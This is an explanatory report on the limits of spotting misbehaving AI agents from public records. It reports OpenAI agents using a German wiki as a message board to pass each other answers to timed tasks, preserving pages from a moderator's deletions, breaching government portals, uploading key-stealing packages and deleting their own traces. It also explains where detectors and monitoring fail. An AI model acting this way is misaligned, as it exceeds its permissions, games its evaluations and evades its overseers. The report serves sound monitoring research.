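# The limits of detecting misbehaving AI agents from public activity

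## What outside observers see and what they must infer

AI agents are AI models that use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to take actions over many steps with little or no human instruction between them. Some of those actions leave records on the open internet, including in wikis, code repositories, web archives and social platforms. In 2026, researchers, journalists and volunteers searched these records for agents that were doing things nobody had authorised. Anyone can do this without permission from the companies that build the agents, but it is difficult because a public record is seldom enough to establish who acted or why.

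DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers, had received 20 edits in ten years, according to *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026). On 16 June 2026, an edit added a message that *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reproduces. The message opens with "URGENT #3 CONFIRMED: Nevada", mentions a "17-second deadline", gives the answer 20,369 and is signed GrocerySequenceAgentApr27. About twenty minutes later, a message with a different signature gave the same number.

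A stranger could conclude little more from that edit than that somebody or something saved this text on this page, and that the writer was in a hurry over a figure for Nevada, or wanted to seem so. According to the timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), the wiki's moderator had been dealing with odd new pages since 2 June and took them for spam, which was a sensible reading. Von Arx and colleagues later read the same pages as a message board where agents, many of them signing as OpenAI's, passed each other answers to timed web-lookup tasks. The single edit fits both readings. Thousands of other edits support the second, but its proponents still call it a "best guess".

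### Seven questions in one

An operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent. Misbehaviour is an action by an agent that its operator did not authorise or that breaks the rules of a service the agent uses. A public trace is a record of an agent's action that anyone can read. An outside observer is someone with no access to the agent's reasoning, its operator's logs or the platform's private data.

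"Detecting a misbehaving agent" then turns out to contain seven questions:

1. Did the action leave a record?
2. Did an agent do it, or a person, or a simple script?
3. Was it misbehaviour?
4. Whose agent was it?
5. What was the agent trying to do?
6. What is the agent capable of?
7. How much else happened that the observer missed?

Whether a record exists depends on site settings that nobody chose with agents in mind. DseWiki keeps every edit longer than 64 characters, while Fractal, another wiki the agents used, keeps those over 100, so a few deleted pages are permanently lost. Even when an episode is well preserved, its size depends on what one counts. Cornelißen distinguishes the figures in circulation. The researchers estimate about 18,000 posts across six wikis, while the data they published contains 14,666 edits, 13,403 of them on DseWiki.

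A surviving edit does not establish what kind of author wrote it. A signature is only text, and Von Arx and colleagues found agents on the wiki impersonating its moderators. Examining a single action closely may not help either. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how open sources might reveal AI systems outside human control, drew on interviews with three security and safety experts. It reports that in a single step, such as the response to a firewall block, there is almost no observable difference between an AI acting autonomously and one directed by a person. Three interviews are limited evidence, but the case for agents on DseWiki does rest on the volume of messages and how they fit together, and hardly at all on any single message.

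Even when an agent openly declares itself, observers may misjudge how much it acted on its own. In March 2026 an account called TomWikiAssist began writing Wikipedia articles. Its user page disclosed the use of AI, and its operator was Bryan Jacobs, a technology executive, according to International Business Times UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). Wikipedia blocked the agent for creating articles without approval, and it then published blog posts complaining about the editors. In one post, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, it wrote of its article topics, "I chose them." Observers could answer four of the seven questions because there was a record, a self-declared agent, a broken rule and a named operator. But a reader of the blog could still have been wrong about whose idea it was. Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might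 have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, and Gizmodo took this remark to undermine the idea of a fully autonomous protest.

Outside observers can check an agent's activity against a site's rules much more easily than against its operator's restrictions. Wikipedia allows bots if their owners disclose them and community editors approve them, and the OpenAI agents that the Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2026 had met neither condition (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). DseWiki's rules are less help in judging the edits there, because anyone had been free to edit the site for 25 years. The main reason to call those edits misbehaviour is that OpenAI's developers had meant to stop the agents from writing to the internet at all, which outsiders had to infer largely from the agents' own messages. The label remains in dispute, and OpenAI objected to calling the activity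 hacking, according to the AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* entry.

Similar traces can deserve different verdicts, which a tally of "agent edits" would not show. On DseWiki, agents left notes about their tasks and other agents used them to cheat. Agents also left notes about their tasks on Etherpad, a note-taking tool that Wikimedia hosts, but the foundation concluded that this "did not appear to turn into coordination". In a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the foundation wrote that almost all of the wiki edits it found "were testing" and that none were on pages visible to general readers. Greig adds that some were "potentially malicious".

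Observers can know that an agent broke a rule without knowing who operated it. Business Today (2026) reported that about half the names on DseWiki, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a link to OpenAI. Others, such as "GrocerySequenceAgentApr27", did not. A volunteer group called Swarmchasers has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, but Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) notes that most of the new sites have no known company behind them. The volunteers can read the posts but cannot see who was running the agents. Even the Wikimedia Foundation, which was better placed than any outside observer because it was investigating its own sites, wrote only that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents. The operator could settle the question if it chose to. According to Fortune (2026), Democratic congressman Pat Ryan said that OpenAI refused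 to answer when he and a colleague asked, after an earlier incident, whether it knew of similar cases.

Agents' objectives are even harder to infer. When the evaluation group METR (2026) investigated the July attack by OpenAI agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, it had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). Von Arx and colleagues had only the agents' posts. They could not tell whether the lookup tasks were part of training or testing, and they say the chains of thought would probably reveal much more about motives.

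Observers also can't infer an agent's capability from a successful action. Cornelißen explains that later groups of agents received the same questions as earlier ones, so they could find ready-made answers on the wiki. In the second message about Nevada, an agent reports answering "instantly", but it may have copied the answer, 20,369, rather than researched it quickly. The trace is decent evidence that agents could find and use each other's notes, but poor evidence of what any one of them could do alone in 17 seconds.

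Public evidence can also go unnoticed until someone looks for it. The DseWiki edits were public from May, but they came to light only in late August, when two of the researchers went looking for unauthorised AI behaviour, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. Bollinger and colleagues published their study on 23 June, the day after the main run of edits stopped. They wrote that they could not validate their methods against real incidents because none had been confirmed, yet thousands of candidate records were on an open website at the time. Axios reports that an independent researcher was sharing further sites within hours of Von Arx and colleagues' publication. This pattern suggests that the number of known cases depended at least as much on how hard people searched as on how many cases there were. Inside access reduces this problem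 but does not remove it, since METR's data also lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity.

Doubt also compounds along the chain. Let A stand for "an agent did it", M for "it was misbehaviour", O for "this operator ran it" and G for "this was its goal". The probability of the whole story is

P(A, M, O, G) = P(A) × P(M | A) × P(O | A, M) × P(G | A, M, O),

where the bar means "given". An observer who is 90% sure at every step should be only about 66% sure of the full account. A headline of the form "company X's agent tried to do Y" asserts all four at once.

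### Scoring a detector

A detector, in the broad sense, is any procedure that flags some cases and passes over others. It can be a trained classifier or a volunteer with a list of suspicious phrases. Suppose one reads 1,000 wiki edits, of which 50 are really misbehaviour, with these invented results:

| | Misbehaviour | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
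| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 40 / 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 95 / 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true, here 40 / 135, or about 30%. More than two thirds of the alarms are false, even though the detector catches most of the misbehaviour and flags few innocent edits, because innocent edits far outnumber true cases (Bayes' rule gives the general relation).

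An outside observer sees only the right-hand column of this table, which shows 135 flagged edits and 865 others. Filling in the rest requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what each case really was. To measure precision, the observer needs to investigate only the flagged edits. Measuring recall takes more work, because the ten misses are scattered among the 865 unflagged edits, and a random check of a hundred would find about one. The table also omits misbehaviour that left no trace, so recall here covers only edits that left a record.

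What counts as a correct detection also depends on what the detector is meant to find. A detector of AI agents should flag one that edits Wikipedia with full approval, but a detector of misbehaviour should not. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, the researcher who found further sites within hours, had told his own AI agent to search for the odd names and repeated phrases in the DseWiki posts. A match is some evidence that the same group of agents was active, but it does not establish whether they were misbehaving. The search would also miss an agent that writes differently.

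Many detectors give each case a score and leave the user to choose a threshold. A lower threshold raises recall and usually lets in more false positives. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores above a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting as half. If two true cases score 0.9 and 0.6, and three innocent ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the true case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC compares one true case with one innocent case, it doesn't reflect how rare true cases are, and a detector with a very good AUC can still produce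 mostly false alarms.

### Social bots as a precedent

The closest precedent is the detection of social bots, which *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2024) defines as social media accounts that are partly controlled by algorithms and can post and interact automatically. Bot researchers also relied on data that platforms let them see, and they lost much of it in 2023, when Twitter (renamed X later that year) ended free access to its data interface and many projects stopped. Ground truth was scarce for them too. Early versions of Botometer, a public tool that scores Twitter accounts, had an AUC of 90% to 94%, but the team had only a few collections of labelled accounts to train on, and accuracy fell on accounts unlike those. The bots also kept adapting. Botometer's score was the fraction of the classifier's decision trees that voted "bot", but users very commonly misread it as the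 probability that the account was automated. The team eventually replaced the percentage with a scale from zero to five.

Detecting misbehaving agents differs from detecting bots in two ways. The smaller difference is the amount of material. Botometer drew more than 1,000 features from an account's profile, posts, timing and social connections, whereas a one-off wiki signature provides a few lines of text and a time. The larger difference is that a bot detector only has to classify an account, while someone monitoring agents must also work out the agent's objective, because an AI system acting outside human direction, which is Bollinger and colleagues' subject, can leave the same trace as a person who deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Bot researchers could pay people to label accounts, with some error. It is hard to see how anyone could label the objective behind GrocerySequenceAgentApr27's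 edit from the edit alone.

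## Which agent actions leave a public record

Researchers could read the Nevada message in August because DseWiki's software had logged the edit in June, published the log, kept the entry and let visitors look through old entries. If any of these steps is missing, an outside observer will find little or no trace of an action, and most actions lack at least one. When a program only reads a web page, for example, the site usually records the visit in a server log that only its administrators can open.

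DseWiki also happens to publicly log the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) of anyone who visits, according to *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The researchers could therefore see that addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June, the day before the main run of edits stopped.

### Four ways to lose a record

A service may never log an agent's action. Some AI suppliers let business customers turn off all logging of inputs and outputs, as Bollinger and colleagues note, and no leak or court order can then recover the text from the supplier. Logs that do exist can omit whether AI was involved. One security practitioner told Bollinger's team that network defenders don't currently record this, because it makes no difference to stopping an attack.

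Most existing logs stay private. The 70,000 messages and files that METR examined came from a package server, a machine that stores software components, inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI, its agents had unexpectedly begun to communicate with one another through the server. No outsider could read those messages. When METR reported in late August that roughly 1,200 agents had used the server as a message board, Willison called that number the report's biggest revelation.

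Some services publish only part of what they log. Urlquery.net, a security service that opens suspicious links and reports what it finds, runs both public and private scans. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attempts by agents to hack data providers in May and June, all found in the service's public records. One target was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. All three attempts seem to have failed, but the researchers could not rule out that agents had succeeded through private scans or by other routes.

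On the day Cable and colleagues published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had got into government websites. In June, the agents had broken into a Medicare data portal that held private information, though they did not reach individuals' medical records (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) identifies the portal as a statistics service of Services Australia, a different agency from the one in the scanner's records. OpenAI discovered the access in August and told the authorities in September, through a general email address (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). The break-in became known through the company and the government, not through the public scans that Cable and colleagues studied, which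 showed a failed attempt on the other agency.

Other records became public by accident. According to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026), agents requested a single Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, and the university's public statistics page listed the requests. A log that anyone could read recorded the agents' queries for FBI crime data, along with one user's access key. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses records from the Portuguese web archive Arquivo.pt to trace more than 200,000 requests that agents made to a US Department of Education site on 17 June. The archive has these requests only because the agents sent them through it. Any that reached the department by another route would be in the department's own logs, which outsiders cannot see.

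Whether a public record survives depends on the site's retention rules and its moderators. According to Business Today, DseWiki's moderator deleted about 100 pages a day at the height of the activity, while the agents created about 400, and the clean-up continued for five weeks after the edits stopped. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, which keeps only text of at least 64 characters. If an agent had saved only the words "URGENT #3 CONFIRMED: Nevada", which come to 27 characters, other agents could have read them that day, but nobody could have recovered them after the moderator deleted the page. Because the history keeps long explanations but not short answers, an observer who studies the surviving edits will probably think the agents were wordier than they were.

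Services also delete records for good reason. RubyGems, the public registry where Ruby programmers share code, received over 2,000 packages from agents on 11 and 12 May and soon removed more than 500 malicious ones, according to Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*. Leaving them up would have endangered users, but removal also takes evidence from the first place an investigator would look. Kitts and colleagues relied on publicly available packages, which showed that agents had tried to steal users' access keys but not whether they had succeeded.

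A record can also be public but unlikely to be found. During the July attack on Hugging Face, agents used a public link-shortening service to create almost a million short links containing encoded material from the attack. Forman, Kharlov and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, found the links in September, after a link scanner's records led them to a dozen. To find the rest, they had to collect millions of the service's links and write programs to decode them, because the agents had used hundreds of different encodings. Anyone could have opened the links for more than two months. Hugging Face had investigated the attack and knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but did not know about these links.

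### Twelve traces in three tiers

Bollinger and colleagues tried to catalogue such traces in June 2026, before investigators had publicly tied any of these cases to OpenAI's agents. They were a small team working over twelve weeks, and they interviewed 14 practitioners, including AI security engineers and people who use open sources to monitor nuclear proliferation. They sorted traces into three tiers by the access an observer needs:

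- **Open** traces are available to anyone with ordinary search tools. Examples are changes to public code repositories, access keys that people leak there, and reports in AI incident databases.
- **Semi-open** traces require a view of a whole platform or network, such as one that shows an account working around the clock.
- **Closed** traces, such as a provider's log of each request to a model, require inside access, legal process or physical access to the machine.

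The closed tier has the most detail about what an agent did. It includes the messages on OpenAI's package server, while DseWiki's edits are in the open tier.

The study also rates twelve traces by how feasible they are to monitor and how much they would help detection.

| Trace | Feasibility | Detection value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that users share of manipulative or disobedient AI behaviour | High | High |
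| Output far more thorough than the task needs, or skill out of proportion to the goal | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide the real extent of an AI system's activity | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies of the system appearing elsewhere | Low (high with regulatory access) | High |
| Purchasing records, budgets and filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
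| Public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| The security of vendors and their suppliers | Medium | Medium |
| Statistical habits, such as favoured domain names or cloud providers | Medium | Medium |
| Odd chains of decisions, such as routes a person would not take | Medium | Medium |
| Activity at a pace or for a duration no human could manage | Medium | Low (easy to mimic) |

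These ratings are judgements based on interviews and reading, not measurements. The evidence is strongest for shared transcripts. Bollinger and colleagues cite the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which analysed more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026. It identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden goals while avoiding oversight. But this method depends on a user noticing something odd and posting it. Agents that work on internal tasks without talking to a user, as those on DseWiki apparently did, won't produce such transcripts.

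The RubyGems episode gives some idea of what a mismatch between skill and goal looks like. Kitts and colleagues report that the security companies that examined the packages in May were confused about their purpose, because the packages collected information from UK local government sites that was already public. The companies had noticed a useful anomaly, but Kitts and colleagues did not publish their case that OpenAI's agents were responsible until September.

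Network traffic looks less promising for outsiders than Bollinger and colleagues suggest. An agent that depends on a leading model has to send each step of its reasoning to one of a few large providers. Bollinger and colleagues call this traffic the most reliable detection point currently available and list it among the signals that observers can monitor without privileged access. Elsewhere, they acknowledge that it is cloud providers and companies selling access to models who see this traffic. A volunteer at home cannot watch a stranger's connection. Even a network operator would struggle, because ordinary software developers generate so much traffic of the same kind that only unusual volumes or timings stand out.

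### Where the agent runs

What outsiders can see also depends on how somebody has deployed the agent. Bollinger and colleagues describe four arrangements.

| Deployment | Who holds the detailed logs | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted: an organisation runs the agent for its own use in a managed cloud environment | The organisation and the model's provider | Log files or dashboards exposed by mistake, or data leaked by staff using unapproved AI tools |
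| Embedded: a vendor supplies the agent inside a software product | Mainly the vendor, with a filtered view for clients | The vendor's general security, and any published list of software components |
| Hybrid: the agent acts on a local machine but reasons through a cloud model | The machine's owner and the model's provider | Connections to the provider, given a view of the network |
| Fully local: the agent and a downloaded model run on the operator's hardware | The operator | Flaws the agent introduces into public code, or data it leaks there |

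The study concludes that outsiders can see less of what agents do as deployment moves from cloud-hosted to hybrid to fully local. The public loses little, since even a cloud-hosted agent is, in the study's words, "almost entirely opaque" from outside, and leaves public traces only when something has gone wrong in how the organisation manages it. The loss of third-party logs matters more, because a regulator could ask a cloud provider for its records, but only the operator holds a fully local agent's logs.

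This scheme is mostly about where an agent runs, whereas the 2026 investigators mostly saw where agents acted. OpenAI's agents ran in the company's own closed environment, yet they left thousands of public records because they wrote to other people's websites. A fully local agent that edited DseWiki would have left the same kind of record. Bollinger and colleagues allow for this in places, such as in their discussion of code repositories and incident reports from people who have dealt with a rogue agent. But none of their twelve entries describes agents messaging each other on a public website, which was the trace that prompted the search for more.

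They conclude that open-source monitoring is worth building now as a complement to inside access, but that it cannot, on its own, detect loss of control (AI systems operating outside human direction) in real time or with high confidence. They had not validated their framework on real incidents, but the 2026 cases support their point about real-time detection. The gap between the earliest reported activity and publication was about 11 weeks for the Hugging Face links, about 15 for DseWiki, and nearly 29 for the link scanner, not counting weaker evidence of activity in 2025.

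Bollinger and colleagues also concede that they don't know how long traces typically last before someone deletes them. Some records in the 2026 cases survived for months, but we can't estimate a typical lifespan from those cases because investigators would never have found the records that disappeared sooner.

### Why the 2026 agents were visible

The agents on DseWiki were not supposed to write to the internet, but they improvised with public services, as other OpenAI agents did that year. In *The Great Escape*, an analysis for the security research group Cisco Talos, Fetterman (2026) argues that constraints in the agents' test environment led them to do this, and that using public services made their activity traceable. Agents with a private server would have had little reason to use an old German-language wiki.

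A message board also has to last long enough for others to read it. When one agent noticed that DseWiki's moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ", which helped preserve the evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had less use for a lasting record. Forman and colleagues report that these agents tried to delete traces of their work.

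As a result, the cases observers see differ systematically from the ones they don't, which is known as a selection effect. Suppose that restricted agents and agents with private servers each commit 100 acts of misbehaviour, but the restricted agents leave public traces of 60 and the others of only 5. An observer would find 65 cases, 92% of them involving restricted agents. Both groups misbehaved equally often, but the observer could easily conclude that restrictions cause misbehaviour.

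Fetterman notes that purpose-built attack systems largely use their own infrastructure, so they don't leave some of the traces visible in the OpenAI case. Even for OpenAI's agents, his description of the activity as "fully traceable through public records" is overstated, because public records don't include the agents' reasoning, and it took disclosures by OpenAI and Australian officials to reveal the Medicare breach.

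### Coverage

Coverage is the share of misbehaviour that leaves any public trace at all. It sets a ceiling on what a detector that uses public traces can find. Suppose agents commit 1,000 acts of misbehaviour, coverage is 0.3, and a detector has a recall of 0.9 on the acts that leave a trace. Then 300 acts leave a trace and the detector flags 270 of them, so the share of all misbehaviour it finds is

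0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

If 300 of 1,000 acts of misbehavior leave a public record and a detector catches 90% of those, it finds 270 acts and misses 730. Its developers could still truthfully advertise 90% recall. Perfect recall would increase the share of all acts found from 27% to only 30%, whereas the same detector would find 45% if half of the acts left a public record.

Coverage, the share of acts that leave a public record, depends on logging, publication and retention. If services log 80% of 1,000 acts, publish the logs for half of those and keep three quarters of what they publish, coverage is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.3, or 300 acts. Public records that are hard to find still count toward coverage, but poor search tools reduce how many acts investigators find. If investigators can reach only half of the 300 recorded acts and their detector flags 90% of those, they find 135 of the 1,000.

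Nobody knows the coverage of the 2026 searches, and estimating it is a separate problem. Coverage falls when a moderator deletes pages and rises when a company releases its logs. It probably also varies by kind of act. A wiki edit is likely to leave a public trace because wikis publish text, while a message on a company's internal server is very unlikely to. In Australia, the scanner's public records included a failed attempt, but the successful break-in was discovered by other means. This evidence comes from only one country, but if serious acts generally leave fewer public traces than minor ones, the 27% that a detector finds will make agents' misbehaviour look milder than it is.

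## Telling agents from people and from simple scripts

An observer who has a public record still has to work out what produced it. A person, an agent or a simple script (a program that follows fixed steps, with no AI model choosing them) could have posted the Nevada message on DseWiki, and the edit would look the same in each case. A person can also tell an agent exactly what to write, so that the agent posts text the person chose.

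Researchers use five kinds of evidence: what a visitor declares about itself, the technical fingerprints of its connection and browser, its timing, the content it produces, and its links to other accounts. The public can often see posting times, content, links between accounts and some declarations. Usually only the visited site can see the fingerprints, which have given the most accurate results in controlled tests.

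### Agents that declare themselves

The easiest agent to identify is one that announces itself, as TomWikiAssist did on its Wikipedia user page. Automated visitors can also identify themselves to a website through the user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser or bot and is sent with each request. This line can contain anything, as can a signature on a wiki. Many browsing agents run on ordinary Chromium browsers (the family that includes Chrome) and send the same generic line as a person's browser.

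Web Bot Auth is an emerging scheme that makes such declarations hard to forge. A bot's operator creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The bot uses the private key to sign part of a request, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so the site can be confident whose bot sent the request.

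The scheme is voluntary, however. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) names four browsing agents that might not take part (Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern), and notes that agents which do take part can choose when to sign. A site can therefore learn very little from a missing signature. If 900 of 1,000 visitors are people and 100 are agents, 40 of which sign their requests, then 60 of the 960 unsigned visitors are agents. The chance that an unsigned visitor is an agent is about 6%, compared with 10% for all visitors. If the misbehaving agents are all among those 60, the scheme has found none of them.

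Wang and colleagues also sent seven browsing agents to their own test site after turning on the free AI-blocking controls offered by Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites. Six agents completed their tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which appears in its directory of verified bots, so Wang and colleagues think Manus was caught because it identified itself. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore of Cloudflare describe a verified bot as one that declares itself honestly and does not abuse the resulting trust.

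Even a valid signature is of little use to the public, because it is attached to the request, not to the text that the request saves. Someone reading a wiki's edit history would see the signature only if the wiki published it.

People can also pose as agents. Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, was meant for AI agents only. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found its database unprotected and learned that about 17,000 human accounts were behind its claimed 1.5 million agents. Journalists found that the same flaw let a person post as any agent on the site. Every Moltbook account claims to be an agent, so that claim can't help anyone tell which posts a person wrote.

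### What a website can measure

A fingerprint here is a set of details that together distinguish one kind of visitor from another. A browser fingerprint includes screen size, installed fonts and time zone. A behavioural fingerprint describes how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer.

Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks, which were to book a flight, shop online and post in a forum. Each visitor got a separate web address, so the researchers always knew who or what had made a visit. They ran each of the seven agents 1,000 times and had 56 students do each task three times. They then trained a classifier on 418 browser features and 50 behavioural ones, and scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall:

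F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The classifier scored 0.82 with browser features alone and 0.999 with behavioural features alone, where 1 is a perfect score. With both, it made no errors on the test data.

Agents behave differently from people because they control the browser through software. In these tests, every agent's pointer jumped straight to the place it clicked, whereas people's pointers left a continuous path. Browser Use pressed keys about five milliseconds apart. ChatGPT Agent pasted its text with Ctrl+V, even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Browser features were less useful for detection because they mostly describe the computer. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had identical browser fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac.

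In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) added evidence from the network connection. Their framework, MARK, records nearly 190 features, including the timing of requests, how a visitor sets up an encrypted (TLS) connection, and the HTTP headers that describe each request. They ran six agents 30 times each on a purpose-built site and compared them with 30 people and three traditional crawlers (programs that follow links and copy pages). Only two of the agents, AutoGen and Browser Use, clicked a button that stayed hidden until the pointer hovered over a panel.

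| Evidence used by MARK | Overall accuracy | F1 for recognising people |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 85.7% | 0.54 |
| Encryption set-up (TLS) | 76.7% | 0.97 |
| Request headers (HTTP) | 82.0% | 0.95 |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% | 1.00 |
| All four together | 100% | 1.00 |

The top three rows cover agents, people and crawlers. The two rows with perfect scores leave out the crawlers, which never ran the script that recorded behaviour. The combined test only involved telling six agents from one another and from people, although Kang and colleagues describe their 100% accuracy as covering crawlers too.

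The perfect scores may be misleading for other reasons too. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 30 people, its true error rate on similar people could still be nearly 10% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). To protect their privacy, all 30 people used the researchers' laptop, so the network features may partly reflect the laptop. When Kang and colleagues removed features that could reveal the source of a connection, the TLS score for people fell from 0.97 to 0.84, but the behavioural score stayed perfect. The behavioural features are partly specific to this site, because they include which pages a visitor reached. Four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, which made them easier to pick out.

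In the FP-Agent study, the classifier also did worse on tasks that were not in its training data. With behavioural features alone, its F1 fell to 0.63 when the new task was booking a flight, but with browser features added it stayed above 0.93 on every task. Both studies test only agents that were in the classifier's training data, so their results don't measure accuracy on new agents.

Wang and colleagues included no simple scripts, and MARK's crawlers are easy to spot because they don't behave like a browser. A script that drives a real browser would be much harder to tell from an agent, and neither study tests one. Skyvern, for example, is an agent that works through Playwright, an automation tool that ordinary scripts also use. If a script and an agent both make the pointer jump, the jump is good evidence of automation but little evidence of whether an AI model chose where to click.

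A single visit may not fit one category, because a person and an agent can both control it. Cloudflare now runs a script called Precursor on customers' websites that tracks cursor movement and other behaviour throughout a session. Lee and Elmore report 206 million evaluations in one 24-hour period and say that control often shifts from a person to an agent and back, as when a shopper leaves the checkout to an automated assistant.

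All of these methods depend on data that only the website holds. A volunteer reading DseWiki's edit history cannot recover pointer movements or the time between keystrokes, and neither can the wiki's owner unless a script was already recording them. An agent that sends an edit straight to the server, without opening the page in a browser, produces no such data.

### Timing on Moltbook

Outsiders have relied heavily on posting times because they are often public. Li used them to study Moltbook, where the accounts were nominally all agents. Unlike FP-Agent and MARK, Li wanted to know which accounts were acting autonomously and which had a person prompting them.

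Moltbook's agents mostly run on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent on a schedule, known as its heartbeat, to check for things to do. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts an agent whenever they feel like it would make the intervals uneven. To measure this, Li used the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / mean of the intervals.

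Dividing by the mean allows an agent that posts hourly to be compared with one that posts daily. Suppose an account makes five posts, separated by 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes. The mean gap is 30 minutes and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the CoV is about 0.02. If a second account's gaps are 2, 190, 5 and 45 minutes, the mean is 60.5 minutes, the standard deviation is about 76.7 and the CoV is about 1.27. Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced and the rest as mixed. The first account would count as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

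Li collected posts and comments from 55,932 agents over 14 days, but classified only the 9,838 that had posted at least five times, leaving 82% of the agents without a label. Li classed 15.3% of the smaller group as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, or about 2.7% and 9.6% of all the agents. Li also looked for the first account to post each of six viral themes, including a mock religion called Crustafarianism, and found that none of these accounts was clearly autonomous.

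Li had no independent record of which accounts were autonomous, so checked the labels against what happened after the security breach. Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's login credentials, so a person had to reconnect each one. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall (although the study's main result puts the overall share at 54.8%). Li takes this as confirmation that people were behind the irregular accounts and reconnected them quickly.

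This check is weaker than it sounds. Elsewhere in the study, Li attributes a rise in the autonomous share after the restart to regular agents resuming before human operators came back. The two explanations contradict each other, yet Li counts both as support for the method. Li also gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the study are about 68 hours apart. By those times, the site was offline for all of 2 February, yet Li's data for that day include 101 comments from just four accounts.

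The thresholds cause trouble too. By Li's description, an agent decides at each heartbeat whether to post anything. Suppose it does so at random with probability p. The average gap between posts is then 1/p heartbeats and the standard deviation is √(1 − p)/p, so

CoV = √(1 − p).

An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats has a CoV of about 0.71. Li would class it as mixed even if no person had intervened since its launch. It would have to post at more than three quarters of its heartbeats to count as autonomous.

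A long outage can also make a regular agent look human-influenced. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with ten of these intervals and one gap of 44 hours, has a CoV of about 1.5, well inside the human-influenced range. Li describes removing intervals shorter than a second but does not mention removing the shutdown. If the gap stayed in the data, it would have made some of the most regular agents look human-influenced.

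Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found accounts that were plainly automated but had irregular timing. Of the 100 most active Moltbook agents still running at the end of a 40-day period, 99 had a CoV well above 0.7. These agents typically acted in rapid bursts separated by long pauses. The busiest took 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. This shows that uneven timing can come from software working in batches, but it does not directly test Li's labels, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, whereas Li left comments out.

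### What timing shows about who chose the content

Even if Li's method identified every agent running on a schedule, it would not reveal who decided what those agents posted. *When Agents Talk* (2026), another study of Moltbook, explains that operators write configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Some of these files probably control the agent tightly, and others leave it more choice. An operator could write "promote this cryptocurrency" in the file once, and the agent would post advertisements on an even schedule for weeks. Li's method would class the agent as autonomous, although a person had chosen its message.

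Li accepts that this can happen. Li searched posts for signs of human prompting, such as promotional language and phrases reporting a finished task, and found that they had almost no association with timing (0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1). Li concludes that timing and content capture separate aspects of human influence. That is possible, but the association would also be weak if at least one of the two measures had little to do with human influence.

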